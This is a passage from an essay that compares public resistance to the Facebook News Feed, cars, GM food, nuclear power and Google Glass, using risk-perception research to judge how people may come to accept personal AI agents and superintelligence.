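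Zuckerberg's first reply included the words "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." Three days after the launch, he apologized and gave users controls over what the feed showed about them. Users still couldn't turn it off (Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed*), but the organizers said the controls dealt with most of their complaints (International Business Times' *Facebook listens to protests, adds privacy controls*). Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* (2006) reported that page views, flat all year, had risen by over 40% in a month. Facebook also opened to anyone with an email address that September, so the increase can't all be attributed to the feed.

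*Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (boyd, 2008) gives a good explanation of why the anger over Facebook's News Feed passed. Anyone willing to click through profiles could already see the same information, so people were mainly upset by a feeling of exposure, which is easier to get used to than a real loss.

But the dispute could have ended without anyone changing their mind. By 2016 more than 1.5 billion people used Facebook's feed every day. The 10 million users of 2006 would have made up less than 1% of them, so Facebook would have looked just as successful even if every protester had kept hating the feed.

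The argument over feeds also came back in another form. Students in 2006 objected to what the feed showed their friends, but the later complaint is about its effects on the person reading it, which took years to become clear. *How algorithms and a 'Like' button ruined the internet* (Cuthbertson, 2026) discusses feeds at a time when social media bans for children are in the news, and Meta's August settlement over young users limits how long teenagers can scroll by default.

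People took a generation to accept cars. Around 1900 mostly rich people drove, and everyone else had to get out of their way. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from its roads in 1900, and its voters kept the ban until 1925. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device in every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

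By then many of those voters were drivers. Ford had cut the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300, and the number of cars in the United States grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to 23 million in 1929. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how motoring groups also changed people's idea of what a street was for, partly by ridiculing pedestrians as "jaywalkers".

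The car is probably the best precedent for Zuckerberg's plan, because people who had only faced its dangers also got its benefits once they could afford one. But the cars they accepted came with more and more rules. States introduced driving tests, and in 1966 Congress provided for national safety standards. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the early 1920s.

People can accept a technology without accepting company control of it, as happened with railroads and electricity, two of Zuckerberg's own examples. Hardly any of the Americans who wanted these companies regulated wanted to give up trains or electric light. Farmers depended on trains but spent years protesting against what the railroads charged them, and in 1887 Congress created a commission to oversee the railroads. New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most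 other states followed.

### Where opposition lasted

Genetically modified (GM) food started well in Europe. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labeled and good value, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them. Then British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, and American exporters shipped GM soybeans mixed with ordinary ones. A scientist also said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, a claim other scientists disputed. By 1999 the purée was no longer on sale. A company can't treat early popularity, such as Muse's first 10 million users, as proof that people have made up their minds.

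The European Commission's 2010 survey tracks over time the share of people, among those with an opinion, who thought GM food should be encouraged.

| Country | 1996 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 35% | 44% |
| Italy | 51% | 42% | 24% |
| Greece | 49% | 14% | 10% |
| Germany | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 23% | 16% |

Only Britain shows a clear recovery in support for GM food after 2005, and support there was still below its 1996 level. Across the EU in 2010, 27% of all respondents supported GM food and 57% did not. Fourteen years without a proven case of illness had not persuaded most people to support it, though few had knowingly eaten any.

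Politicians responded by requiring labels, pausing new approvals and, from 2015, letting each country ban GM crops from its fields. The EU has approved only one GM crop for growing, an insect-resistant maize, and Spain has about 95% of the planted area, according to Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*. The planted area fell from 136,338 hectares across four countries in 2016 to under 100,000 in 2022 across the two still growing it, according to Noisette (2022), in *Europe*.

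Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops has been much less effective against imports. Last December the European Commission authorised or renewed the use of four GM crops for food and animal feed, after member states failed to reach the required majority for or against (*Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025). Meat from animals that ate GM feed needs no GM label, so shoppers have little reason to notice the imports.

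Worry about GM food may also have faded. In *Food safety* (2025), a survey for the European Food Safety Authority, only 6% of respondents mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when asked what concerned them most about food. Some people may have come round. Others may not think about GM food because the rules keep most of it out of the shops, and they could object again if those rules were removed.

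In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes lighter rules for plants whose changes could have come from ordinary breeding. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides, the main selling points of the first GM crops, are excluded and still fall under the older rules, including national bans. So after 30 years Europe is easing the rules for a different product from the one people rejected.

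A nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, releasing little radiation. The Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 people within months and spread fallout across Europe. The next year, Italians voted for measures that ended their nuclear program. After Three Mile Island, nobody in the United States began building another reactor until 2013, though utilities had already canceled many orders before 1979 because of high costs.

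Support for nuclear energy has risen and fallen since. In 2010, 39% of EU citizens were optimistic about it, and the share was rising. The Fukushima disaster followed in 2011, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favored nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Fortune reported in a May 2026 headline that Americans would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center, "by a lot". People can come round to a technology after a disaster, but their support can also fall again.

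Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, was on sale for a much shorter time. Google began selling it to selected buyers in 2013 for $1,500. Some bars and cinemas banned it, and people called its wearers "Glassholes". In a 2014 poll by the research firm Toluna, 72% of Americans gave privacy as a reason for not wanting to wear it. Google stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015. Its price and limited uses probably hurt sales too.

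Meta's camera glasses have since sold in the millions. They cost far less than Google Glass and look like ordinary glasses, so they are more appealing to wear and harder for others to notice. Bystanders still object to being filmed, much as they did in 2013, so the sales reflect buyers' interest more than greater acceptance among the people being filmed.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who gained | Who bore the risk | Could people avoid it? | Who controlled it | What ended the dispute |
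|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed | Users and Facebook | Users | Only by leaving Facebook | Facebook | New controls and habit |
| Cars | Rich drivers, later most households | Everyone on the street | No | Each car's owner | Cheap cars and traffic rules |
| GM food in Europe | Mostly seed companies and farmers | Shoppers, as they saw it | Yes, where food had labels | Seed companies | Unresolved, with few products on sale |
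| Nuclear power | Electricity users | Mostly people living nearby | No | Utilities and governments | Partly resolved after decades |
| Google Glass | Wearers | People around them | Only by avoiding wearers | Google | Google withdrew it |

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Calestous Juma (2016), a scholar of technology and development at Harvard, offers an explanation that fits the first two columns. He argues that disputes grow worse when people think a small group will get the benefits while the risks spread more widely. He also thinks that economic worries often lie behind worries about health or morality. After mechanical refrigeration appeared in the mid-19th century, for example, it alarmed the businesses that sold natural ice, and a debate followed over whether refrigerated food was safe (TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies*).

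Juma's account works well for cars, where opposition faded as the benefits spread. It also helps with GM food, because the first crops saved farmers trouble without making anything taste better. But a comparison in the European Commission's survey suggests that benefits are only part of the story:

- 27% supported GM food in general.
- 33% supported apples with a disease-resistance gene from another species, such as a bacterium, after hearing that they would need less pesticide.
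- 55% supported apples with a resistance gene from wild apples, which offered the same benefit.

Naming a benefit was associated with a difference of 6 points, and taking the gene from another apple with a further 22 points. People seem to have cared both about what they would get from the apple and about what scientists had done to it.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the danger. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences between hazards. *Dread* risks seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly shared. *Unknown* risks are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted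 government to restrict it.

In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The students and League members thought nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were worried about a disastrous year. Nuclear power also seemed unfamiliar and outside their control, whereas drivers face a familiar danger and feel that they control it.

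These qualities also help explain why one accident can do so much damage to public acceptance. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) ask why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large costs. Part of their answer is that people treat some accidents as signals. They learn little about trains from a train crash, but they took Three Mile Island as a sign that reactor operators did not understand the technology.

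Neither Juma nor Slovic treats objectors as an obstacle that simply disappears with time. In these cases, their objections often changed the product. Facebook added controls within three days, and governments made cars safer. Some of the later acceptance was of these improved versions, which might not have existed if nobody had complained.

### Where personal agents fit

Like the News Feed and the cheap Model T, agents have benefits that users can easily see. Someone whose agent finds them cheaper insurance notices the gain at once, whereas a European shopper could eat GM maize for years without noticing any advantage. This is the best reason to expect that many people who now say they have no interest in an agent will change their minds once a friend shows them one.

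The comparison with the News Feed is weaker for bystanders. The protesters who felt exposed in 2006 were Facebook users, so they also got something from it. Priya gets nothing when Tom's agent reads her message about her depression. She is more like someone sitting opposite a Glass wearer, but with less chance to object because she can't see the agent.

Companies could try to win Priya over by giving her an agent too. She might then mind less, as pedestrians minded traffic less once they drove. But her own agent wouldn't take her diagnosis out of Tom's files or give a bookkeeper back the job that an agent now does. People without agents could also find it harder to rent an apartment or get an answer from a company, just as people who never got a car lost the use of the street.

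The car stops being a useful precedent on the question of control, because Ford had no control over a Model T once a family had bought it. They could keep it for 20 years and have any mechanic repair it. An agent that runs on its maker's computers is more like electricity, which a supplier provides continuously. If people respond to agents as they did to electricity, they will come to depend on them and then demand rules on what the suppliers may charge and do. Meta could prosper under such rules, as many electric companies did, but it would have less control than it has now.

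An agent could move from one of Slovic's two kinds of risk to the other. Today's agents pose mostly small, familiar risks that their users chose to take, such as a wrong booking. Superintelligence has many of the qualities that made people fear nuclear power, and nearly three-quarters of Americans already say they are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People got used to cars, which changed little from one year to the next, but an agent can gain new abilities overnight, so its user may learn little about the current version's dangers from ten years with earlier ones.

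Gradual change could also work in the companies' favor. Facebook introduced the News Feed overnight, which gave users a definite change to protest. If an agent becomes a little more capable every month under the same name, its users may never feel that they are being asked to accept superintelligence. A serious accident could make them face that question. Because many agents run on the same few models, people could reasonably take one agent's disaster as a warning about all of them, much as they did with reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

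Even where people did come round, they could take longer than Zuckerberg's plan allows. Graubünden kept cars out for 25 years, while Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years.
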